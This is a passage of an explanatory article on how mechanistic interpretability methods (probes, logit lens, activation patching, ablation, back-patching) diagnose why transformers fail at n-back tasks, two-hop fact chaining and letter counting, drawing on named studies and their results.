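# Using mechanistic interpretability to explain why transformers fail at tasks

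## Why a failed test does not show what went wrong inside the model

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. Developers judge these models mostly by behavioural evaluation, in which they give a model an input, compare its output with a correct answer and count the errors. A test score shows that a model fails at a task, and often on which items, but different faults inside the model can lead to the same wrong answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour, and one of its uses is to explain failures. Researchers read the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and measure what happens to the output.

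### One decline, several explanations

The n-back task, which psychologists use to measure working memory, is a good example. A person sees letters one at a time and reports whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In 1-back, the person compares each letter with the previous one. In 3-back, the person has to keep three letters in mind and update them at every step, and people typically do much worse.

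Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5, the model that then ran ChatGPT. For each n from 1 to 3, they built 50 sequences of 24 letters, each with 8 matches and 16 non-matches, and told the model to answer "m" for a match and "-" otherwise. They scored the answers by sensitivity (d'), which measures how well a model separates matches from non-matches. It is 0 at chance, and a model cannot raise it simply by answering "no match" more often. They took a d' of about 1 to mean that a model had reached its limit. GPT-3.5 fell to about that level at 3-back, even when they told it after each answer whether it was right or asked it to reason step by step. They concluded that the model has a working-memory limit strikingly similar to the human one, and suggested that the limit might come from its architecture.

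This reading fits a transformer awkwardly, because the whole sequence stays in its input and it does not have to hold earlier letters in a small store.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, used the same letter sequences but changed the form of the answer. The model had to name both the current letter and the letter it took to be n places back, as in "a and k are different", so a wrong answer showed which letter it had retrieved. Four weaker models named the correct letter on only 9 to 15% of 2-back steps. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, named the previous letter almost every time, so it was doing 1-back instead. If a human participant had made these errors, an experimenter would have concluded that the person had misunderstood the instructions.

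GPT-3.5 was in a middle group, retrieving the correct letter 51% of the time on 2-back and 43% on 3-back. Models in this group tend to start with the right task and then switch to an easier one. Hu and Lewis observed this in Gemma 2 27B, where 1-back answers overtook 2-back answers about halfway through a sequence. When they inserted 1-back errors among the model's earlier answers, it went on to make more of them. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved the correct letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. After worked examples of increasing difficulty, it still got about 85% of its judgements right at 10-back. Llama is also a transformer, so the architecture alone cannot explain a limit of three letters. Hu and Lewis conclude that the poor scores are due at least in part to models not understanding the task or not keeping to it, but they did not examine the internal mechanisms.

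Gong, first author on the original study, later tested 15 open models in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) and found little drift to an easier task. Some other rule fit the answers better than the instructed one in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and n, all of them in small models at 4-back or beyond. The errors were concentrated on "lures", letters that repeat the current letter at a nearby but wrong distance. At 2-back, the typical model answered "match" to 79% of the lures that were one place off and to 4% of other non-matches.

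Suppose a model given a 2-back task reads k, t, t and answers "match" at the last letter. This is wrong because the last t should be compared with k. Four different faults could produce this answer. The model may have lost the k, or it may be doing 1-back instead. It may be fetching information from the letter next to the right one because it cannot tell adjacent positions apart, or it may find the k but let the neighbouring t affect the decision.

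### What error counts and error types can establish

Behavioural evidence is still useful. The study by Hu and Lewis is largely behavioural, and it seriously weakened the memory-limit interpretation by asking for a more revealing answer and by manipulating the earlier answers. Behavioural tests can show how often a model fails, on which items, what its wrong answers look like and how they change with the prompt. They are also cheap to run, and they work on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. But they cannot in general identify the mechanism behind a failure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations, one of them robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

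Describing errors in more detail rules out some explanations for a failure but leaves others open. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used one language model to analyse the failures of others. The analyst model receives the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the failed answer against each requirement and labels the first major error. A second stage groups the labels into categories. They sampled about 7,000 failures across 83 models and 35 datasets and identified 17 types of error. Errors of logical reasoning were the most common, followed by answers that leave out something the question asked for. On three benchmarks treated as tests of reasoning or mathematics (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were mistakes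 such as miscalculation, miscounting or omission.

That is useful to anyone who reads a low score on such a benchmark as proof of weak reasoning. But the labels describe only the text a model writes. In one of the examples, a Gemini model had to find the positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. It worked out all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1, then gave only one of them as its final answer. The analyst's label, "Incomplete solution set", is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model lost the other two orderings, treated the question as a request for a single solution, or followed a habit from training of ending with one boxed answer. The labels also depend somewhat on how the analyst's instructions are worded. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded them and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, a quarter of the pairs named different errors. They acknowledge that a model's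 output gives only a partial signal of what happens inside it, and that one mistake may have several underlying causes.

An experiment with a control condition can reveal more about a failure and still not identify its mechanism. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) inserted sums into sentences by alternating words with digits and symbols. Some sentences were plausible and others were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." The models then answered a yes/no question about who did what. In one condition the sentence appeared alone, in another the models had to ignore the sums, and in the dual task they had to solve them. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences was largest in the dual task, where they more often answered as if the bartender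 had blended the cocktail. Emura and Sugawara conclude that the arithmetic uses up limited resources, so the models rely on world knowledge instead, much as people do under cognitive load.

The condition with sums to ignore shows that jumbled input alone does not account for the effect. But the dual-task prompt also tells the models to put the quality of the arithmetic above the question about the sentence, and to write out every sum before answering that question. A model following these instructions could show the same pattern as one that ran short of capacity. GPT-4.1 did about as badly when it could ignore the sums as when it had to solve them. Emura and Sugawara leave open whether architecture, training or something else explains the difference from GPT-4o.

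Researchers also use the idea of capacity to explain failures in much larger models. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), retrieval accuracy falls steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interfering material. The study interprets a model's resistance to interference as a measure of its working memory. But this pattern describes only the models' outputs, and a shortage of capacity is one of several things that could produce it.

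### How a transformer reads a prompt and writes an answer

To separate such explanations, one has to know where in the model a fault could lie. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention lets each token position fetch information from other positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. If h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, then

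h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that its additive form lets them break a model's computation down into contributions from separate components.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head can read only from that position and earlier ones. It computes a score for each of these positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to one (a step called softmax), and takes the weighted average of what the positions contain.

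After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets non-experts watch this process. The paper emphasizes that the model predicts the next token at every position of the input, which a chat window does not show. Only the prediction at the last prompt position determines the first token of the reply. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The software appends that token to the input and runs the model again.

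Within one forward pass, information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not back. If layer 20 works out an intermediate result, layer 10 can't use it during that pass, at any position. A model may therefore compute the right fact too late for the layers that needed it. If the model writes the intermediate result as a token, the next pass can use it from the bottom layer up. This is one reason why chain of thought (intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) helps with multi-step tasks. Hu and Lewis saw something similar in n-back. When they had the models list the most recent letters before each judgement, even the weak ones retrieved the right letter much more often.

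A wrong token also becomes input for later tokens. For example, Gemma slid from 2-back to 1-back as each wrong answer added another example of the easier task to the prompt.

### The basic methods

Some methods only read a model's internal vectors. For example, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property from the vectors, such as whether a letter is a true match. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels for comparison, because an expressive classifier can fit even meaningless labels.

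The logit lens applies the unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer instead of the last one, which shows which words already score highest at that point. It can miss information that later layers use, and later layers may change which word ranks first.

Other methods intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, researchers replace an internal vector with one from another run and measure how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the vector at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers Paris, copying that vector was enough to change the answer in this context. The result does not show how the model computed the vector or whether it can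 reach the same answer in other ways.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by replacing it with an average. A drop in performance shows that the model depended on the component, but the absence of a drop proves little because other components may carry the same information. Gong averaged out the ten heads that mattered most in the n-back models, which lowered d' in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n, with a median drop of 0.93. Averaging out ten random heads from the same layers made no difference.

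Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream during a run to change the output. Success shows that the vector's direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. For example, Barez and colleagues note that although researchers have found a direction that makes a model refuse requests or comply with them, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

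A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. If the circuit alone recovers the model's performance, it is sufficient for the tested examples, but the full model may do more than the circuit does. A circuit that reproduces the model's correct answers may also not reproduce its mistakes, so researchers must measure that separately.

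A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features, ideally ones that a person can interpret. It can find candidate features that nobody thought to look for, but it cannot confirm that the model uses them, and many may play no causal role.

All of these methods need to read a model's internal vectors, and most also need to change them. The companies behind the leading systems rarely let outsiders do either. Most mechanistic studies of failures therefore use open models of up to about 10 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Size can affect how a model performs a task as well as its score. In Gong's experiments, ablating the ten most important heads lowered d' by about 1.6 in the smallest models but by only 0.21 in the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests that larger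 models spread the task over more heads.

### Five questions for an explanation of a failure

An explanation of a failure has to say where the path from input to output breaks. Five questions divide up that path:

1. Is the information needed for the correct answer present inside the model?
2. Does it reach the right position, in time for the layers that need it?
3. Does the model use it?
4. Does an intervention on the supposed fault repair the output?
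5. Does the explanation reproduce the model's wrong answers?

Gong set out to decide between two explanations for the n-back errors. The precision account, which came from Gong's earlier work with small transformers, is that attention spreads from the right letter to its neighbours. The interference account is that the model attends to the right letter, but the content of other letters corrupts the decision.

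The model's activations contain the information needed to tell true matches from lures. Gong trained a linear probe to separate the two, and scored it by the chance that a random match gets a higher value than a random lure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 2-back the typical probe scored 1.00. It also correctly classified 95% of the lures that the model had wrongly accepted as matches. The probe read the residual stream at the current letter, where the model writes its "m" or "-", so the information is present at the position where the model needs it. It is strongest in the middle layers and fades towards the output. The model uses it poorly, since its own preference for "m" over "-" scored only 0.63 on the same scale.

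The attention evidence is more mixed. When models missed a true match, the important heads had attended elsewhere in only 16% of cases at 2-back and 7% at 3-back, which counts against the precision account. When models accepted a lure, however, a neighbouring letter had received more attention than the target in over 90% of cases. Gong argues that these heads search for the current letter wherever it occurred before, and on a lure trial it occurred at the lure. This explanation is reasonable, but the attention patterns alone would not settle whether it is correct, and the interventions are stronger evidence.

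If attention were too blurred, sharpening it should help. Gong sharpened it by rescaling the attention scores of the top three heads before the softmax, but the median gain in d' was 0.05 at best. Removing half of the letter content of every earlier item except the target raised d' in 42 of 43 cases, with a median gain of 0.60. False alarms fell from between 20 and 30% to about 10%, while the rate of correctly detected matches hardly changed. Removing a random part of the same size from the vectors had no effect. These results clearly favour interference as the cause, but the repair is not a practical remedy because the experimenter must know in advance which letter is the target. The precision of attention did limit a tiny transformer with a single attention layer, but adding a second layer removed the decline in performance.

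The fifth question gets only a partial answer. Gong models the decision as the sum of a signal, the leaked content of other letters, and noise. If an experimenter removes a fraction α of the leaked content, the model predicts

d'(α) = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²).

S is the strength of the signal, and β is the average push from the other letters, which is negative when lures drive non-matches towards "match". σ_D² and σ_z² are the variances that the other letters and the noise contribute. The formula correctly predicts that removing content helps and reduces false alarms. With a negative β it also predicts that complete removal should work best, but complete removal raised d' by 0.46, less than removing half did. Gong reports this as unexplained. The formula is a simplification that Gong did not derive from the trained weights, and it predicts error rates but not the answer a particular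 model will give to a particular sequence.

The result also does not overturn what Hu and Lewis found. For the internal analyses, Gong supplied the correct answers to all earlier letters in the prompt, so the models could not gradually drift into an easier task by building on their own mistakes. In an ordinary conversation, a model could have both this drift and interference at each letter. It is still unclear which of them made GPT-3.5 fail in 2023, because the researchers who tested it could see its answers but not its internal vectors.

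## Questions that chain two facts

Many language models complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, yet get "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong. Researchers call the combined prompt a two-hop question. The first hop goes from a source entity (the song) to a bridge entity (Lennon), which the question never names, and the second goes from the bridge entity to the answer. The failure is common in smaller models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,029 two-hop questions for which Llama 3 8B answered both single questions correctly. The model got 420 of the combined questions wrong, or 41%.

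The model gives both facts when asked for each one separately, so missing knowledge cannot explain these errors. They also mostly disappear when the model can write "John Lennon" before it answers. The fault must therefore lie in how the model combines the facts when it has to answer immediately, a process researchers call latent reasoning.

### The bridge first, then the answer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed the explanation that later studies have mostly argued with. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave them to six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. A model can answer such a question correctly without chaining facts, for example because "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear together in its training text, so they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly when they deleted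 the song or the word "performer". From the remaining questions, they took one set that each model answered correctly and another set of 202 to 595 that it got wrong even though it answered both single questions correctly.

To find out which entity a vector represents, they used Patchscopes, a method in which the model describes its own vectors. They copied a vector from the two-hop prompt into the placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which lists short descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the vector as encoding Lennon.

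They found that the bridge entity becomes readable first, at the position of "Imagine". In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, this happened at about layer 8 on average in the questions it answered correctly. Information about the bridge then moves to the last prompt position, mostly in the middle layers. One of their tests for this stopped the last position from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. In 78 to 97% of the correctly answered questions, at least one of their tests detected the transfer. Finally, the answer, Yoko Ono, becomes readable at the last position, at about layer 17 in the same model.

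This sequence suggests a reason for the failures. Each layer of a transformer has its own parameters, so a fact that early layers can look up may not be available in later ones. When a prompt names Lennon, the early layers can retrieve his spouse. When the model must first work out that the person is Lennon, the early layers have already run by the time it does, and the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse.

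The timing data support this only weakly. If lateness caused the failures, the bridge should appear later in failed questions than in correct ones. It did in four of the six models, by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. Patchscopes also found the bridge at the position of "Imagine" in 41 to 78% of the failed questions, although the bridge can be readable at a position where the model does not use it.

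### What back-patching can show

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation with an intervention they call back-patching:

1. Run a prompt that the model gets wrong and record the vector at one position in a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, but at an earlier layer, such as layer 5, replace the vector at that position with the recorded one.
3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

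The patch lets layers 5 and above work on a result that the model normally reaches only at layer 20, without adding any outside information. If the early layers can look up the second fact and the later ones can't, the patch should sometimes produce the right answer.

They tried this at the end of the source entity ("Imagine") and at the last prompt position. They counted a question as repaired if any combination of a later source layer and an earlier target layer gave the right answer. The table shows the share of failed questions they repaired and the number of layer combinations possible in each model.

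| Model | Failed questions | Possible layer pairs | Repaired at source entity | Repaired at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 630 | 63% | 62% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 66%" is therefore the best result from six models and two positions, and each result counts a question as a success if any one of its many patches works. Biran and colleagues do not state how many pairs they tried. With hundreds of attempts per question, some successes could be due to chance. If each of 496 patches had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. Real patches on the same prompt are not independent, so this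 is only an illustration, but it shows why the experiment needs a control. They report no control, such as patches with random vectors or with vectors from unrelated questions.

Back-patching reportedly preserved 100% of the correct answers. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an answer counts as preserved if at least one patch leaves it correct, however many others spoil it.

Luck probably doesn't explain all the successful patches, because they follow a pattern. At the last position in LLaMA 2 13B, they mostly move a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts. But at the source entity, patches work best when the vector comes from the lower layers. Biran and colleagues take this to mean that the patch gives the model a better chance at the first hop. If so, some of the repaired questions failed before the second lookup, and the repair rate doesn't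 measure the share of failures caused by a late second lookup. The experiment does show that rerunning part of the computation can correct many wrong answers. Nobody can yet use this to improve a model's answers, because the experimenter has to know the right answer to recognise a successful patch.

### When the bridge competes with the answer

The "too late" explanation accounts for a missing answer but does not predict what the model will say instead. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) examines the wrong answers, using 568 questions about people, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". It compares three candidates in Llama 2 7B: the correct answer (Leopold), the bridge (Mozart's mother, Maria) and the person the model would reach by skipping the mother (Mozart's own wife, Constanze). The model preferred the correct answer in 52.3% of cases, the third person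 in 5.3% and the bridge in 42.4%, so most of its errors were answers to the first half of the question.

Yu and colleagues then traced which neurons raised the probability of each answer, and at which layer and position. The position of "mother" influenced the output much more in the wrong cases than in the correct ones. This is because the vector at "mother" can depend only on the words up to that point, so it is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is". In the shorter prompt that vector has to lead to "Maria", and in the upper layers it pushes strongly towards that name. In the longer prompt, the last position reads the vector at about layer 28 of 32 and also picks up the push towards "Maria". The few remaining layers raise the probability of "Leopold", but they raise that of "Maria" more.

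Yu and colleagues describe this as partial agreement with Biran and colleagues. The second lookup does start late, but it also competes with a strong signal for the bridge. This explanation is more specific because it predicts which wrong name should appear. The two studies also used different word orders, which may account for some of their disagreement. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", the model has processed both relations before it reaches the song, so it can work out the bridge at the song's position. In the Mozart prompts, it must first combine "Mozart" with "mother".

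Their remedy, back attention, is an added attention step that lets a low layer read from higher ones. The model first runs normally. The new step then computes

B = softmax(h_s W_Q (h_t W_K)ᵀ / √d′) h_t W_V W_O,

where h_s holds the vectors at a low layer, h_t holds vectors from higher layers, the four W matrices are trainable and d′ sets the scale of the scores. The model adds B to the low layer and runs again from there. In effect it learns which late results to send back, whereas in back-patching an experimenter tries out the layers one pair at a time.

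Adding back attention at layer 6, which lets that layer read from higher layers, raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% in Qwen2.5 14B, with similar gains in three other models. But Yu and colleagues trained the added step on the task and compared it with models that had no such training, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the question format. A fair control would be to give the same training to an equally large addition that cannot read from higher layers. In a smaller experiment, they trained tiny transformers from scratch on sums of two and three numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a one-layer model with back attention 93.8% and a two-layer model 92.5%. All of these models were trained on the task, so the experiment shows the benefit of back attention more clearly, but it tests arithmetic rather than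 recall of facts.

### Facts the upper layers never learned to look up

Researchers can't tell which facts a pretrained model's training text had already chained together. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing all the facts. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations as arbitrary symbols, linked them into 40,000 single facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts.

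The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when both facts came from the first group. Later in training, it also began to correctly answer questions whose first fact came from the isolated group. It kept failing when the second fact came from the isolated group, no matter how long it trained, although it had learned every fact involved.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to the upper layers, because the first hop was working. With the logit lens, they could read the bridge by layer 5 at the position of the first relation. They also replaced the bridge's vector with one for the same entity taken from a different single fact. During training, the share of questions unaffected by this swap rose together with accuracy on new questions, which suggests that the model learned to represent an entity the same way wherever it appeared.

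The model failed at the second hop because its upper layers had learned to look up only those facts that had appeared as the second step of a training question. For a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into an output, but for a two-hop question the upper layers had to use the bridge to look up the next fact. A linear formula could predict the final vector from the vector at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

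To test this, they continued training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, giving those layers vectors for the entity and the relation instead of the symbols. Although this training included no two-hop questions, accuracy improved substantially on the ones that had always failed. This is more direct evidence than back-patching provides, because the training supplies exactly what is missing according to the explanation.

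A looped transformer runs the same layers twice, so anything the early layers can look up is available on the second run. With this design, accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was an isolated one and to 84% when both were. On sentences built from Wikidata, the same type of model reached 79% and 66% in the same two cases.

This supports Biran and colleagues' idea that later layers may lack a usable copy of a fact, and it adds that they may lack one because training never required it. How far this applies to large models is uncertain, because ordinary text states popular facts in many combinations. The nearest evidence is from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, in which Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not chain two invented facts but could sometimes chain an invented fact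 with one learned in pretraining. One would expect this if pretraining had prepared the familiar fact for use in chains and the new training had not done the same for the invented facts.

### Failures that a missing fact cannot explain

Two further results do not fit an explanation based on where the model stores its facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on facts stated in the prompt. After reading sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", a model had to complete a sentence about Bob's year of birth. The prompt named three years, so guessing would score 33.3%. The best, the 8B transformers, reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text were present.

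These models did not need to retrieve either fact from their parameters, so a fact stored in the wrong layers cannot have caused the errors. They may never have learned to use the result of one search to start another. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning in the training data from early on. But the test measured only outputs, so it can't show which step failed.

Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on longer chains, with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, they too found that the bridge became readable in earlier layers than the answer. But on the four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge became readable at the source entity only at layer 5.6. A strict step-by-step computation would have to produce the first bridge before the answer. Liu and colleagues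 suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once, and that attention in later layers then picks out the answer.

On this view, a model fails because it recalls the later facts too weakly or doesn't select the answer clearly enough. In the failed questions, later entities were harder to read in the early layers, and the answer often did not stand out at the end. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether strengthening the recall in failed questions would improve the answers, so weak recall could be a symptom of some other fault.

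### How well leading models chain facts in 2026

The models in these studies of model internals are small or old, and newer models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and they had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 34% on three-hop questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

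Greenblatt chose questions for which always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly and 96.8% of the chained ones when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge was not the main obstacle for that model. The Gemini figure is less certain, because Google does not let users turn that model's reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the result.

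The type of bridge also matters. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models tested could chain 80% of facts when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year. Nearly all of Greenblatt's questions use a number as the bridge, so they may be harder than questions about singers and their spouses.

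Gemini got its 60% with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. Without filler it got 46%, and Opus 4 fell from 31% to 17%. Filler gives a model more positions but no more layers. If running out of layers were the only problem, filler should help little. The improvement suggests that models also benefit from more room to search for facts in parallel, which might let them find the bridge earlier or more reliably.

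Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model chained two or three steps without error. Allen-Zhu's much smaller models barely did better than guessing on a similar task, so their failure is not a fixed limit of transformers.

In Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does better still. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The API reported no reasoning tokens in any run. One group of questions started from a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. When the prompt named the city, Belgrade, Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt instead described Belgrade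 as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra fell to 70% and Sol to zero. When the model also had to work out the river from Einstein's city of birth, Astra was right 20% of the time. Subramani chose the prompts by hand, so these figures are examples of what Astra can do rather than a general score.

Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suggests this may be why it does so well, since each loop gives it another chance to retrieve facts from the early layers. That matches what Zhang and colleagues saw in their small models, where they could compare the same architecture with and without the loop. But Astra and Sol are different models, so other differences between them could explain the improvement, and Subramani reports that OpenAI credits it to greater intelligence, not looping.

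## Counting the letters in a word

Some of Subramani's questions required GPT-6 Astra to count the letters in an inventor's surname. Earlier language models were notoriously bad at this kind of task, and many failed to count the "r"s in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that a model receives tokens, not letters, and the input doesn't show how each token is spelled. If this explanation were complete, the model would never get the information it needs to answer.

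Splitting words into tokens seems to make letters harder to count, but it can't be the whole problem, because models also miscount things that tokenization doesn't hide. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how many items a list contained. Items made of random characters took up about four times as many tokens as common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately. When a model gave a wrong answer, a linear probe could still recover the correct count from the model's internal vectors in 85 to 96% of cases.

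Other researchers have found the same for letters. They largely agree that the count is represented somewhere inside the model, but disagree about why the model doesn't output it.

### A default answer from the last layers

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. They tested base and chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right answer to their 10,000 prompts was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The base models did little better. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to almost every prompt, while Llama spread its answers about evenly over the three numbers regardless of the word. Most of the chat versions alternated between 1 and 2 and scored about 40%.

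Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and tested them only on words that were not in the probes' training data. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probes were right more than 90% of the time for single tokens in the early layers. At the last token of the word, where the model has to combine several tokens, they were still right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy stayed below 80% at the last prompt position, where the model forms its answer, so some of the letter information present earlier in the model is missing there.

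These figures are not directly comparable with the 33%. The probes' data included words without the letter, and few words contain a rare letter twice, so some probes may only have had to detect whether the letter was present. Long words also tend to contain more of any letter, so a probe could also use word length to predict the count.

To find where the answer goes wrong, Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that each model had failed and applied the logit lens layer by layer. They tracked the gap

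Δp = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer).

The gap widened mostly at the end of the network. The final layer raised the probability of the default answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 3B and 7 points in Llama 3.2 3B. In Qwen, the correct answer lost about 4 points of probability at the MLP in the second-to-last layer, 9 at the attention heads in the last layer and 8 at the last MLP. In Llama, it lost about 7.5 points at the last MLP and almost nothing at the other two components. Datta and colleagues call these components a "negative circuit" because they believe the components actively suppress a correct answer.

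The data also allow a weaker interpretation, because a model that didn't use the count and settled on "1" at the end could produce a similar curve. The gap grows whenever the wrong answer gains, even if the correct one loses nothing, and it has to open at some layer if the model answers wrongly. It is also likely to open late, because *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that in chat versions of the same two models, the logit lens doesn't rank any number first until about three quarters of the way through the layers.

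An ablation could decide between these interpretations. If late components suppress the correct answer, removing them should restore it. Datta and colleagues report no such test. They used activation patching, but only on pairs of prompts where the model already favored the correct answer to the original prompt, so those results concern successes. They found no single attention head that carried the letter information to the end of the prompt.

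### A count that the unembedding does not read

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) looks for the fault in the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector, so only the part of the vector that lies along the row's direction affects the logit.

A small example shows how a model could hold the right count and still give the wrong answer. Suppose the final vector has just two numbers, the count and a constant 1. For a word with three i's it is (3, 1). Suppose the rows for the digits are (0, 2) for "1", (0, 1.5) for "2" and (0, 1) for "3". The logits are then

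- "1": 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2
- "2": 3 × 0 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5
- "3": 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The model answers "1", as it would for any word, because all three rows multiply the count by zero. A probe that reads the first number in the vector would be right every time. If we replace the rows with (1, −0.5), (2, −2) and (3, −4.5) but keep the vectors the same, the logits become 2.5, 4 and 4.5, and the model answers "3". For a word with two i's, the vector is (2, 1), the logits are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and the model answers "2".

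In models from the Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral families, Garcia measured the angle between the direction in which a probe finds the count and the rows for number tokens. The cosine of this angle is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Its absolute value never exceeded 0.032. In Qwen3 8B it averaged 0.016, about the same as the 0.013 for random directions, whereas a probe for the token the model was about to write reached 0.115. Garcia suggests that training never aligned the two because most digits in ordinary text belong to dates, list numbers and the like, and very few state the result of a count.

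Garcia then retrained only the rows for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3 8B, or 36,864 of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy when the model had to choose one of the nine digits.

| Task | Original rows | Retrained rows |
|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% |
| Letters in a word | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Items in a list | 57.7% | 99.2% |

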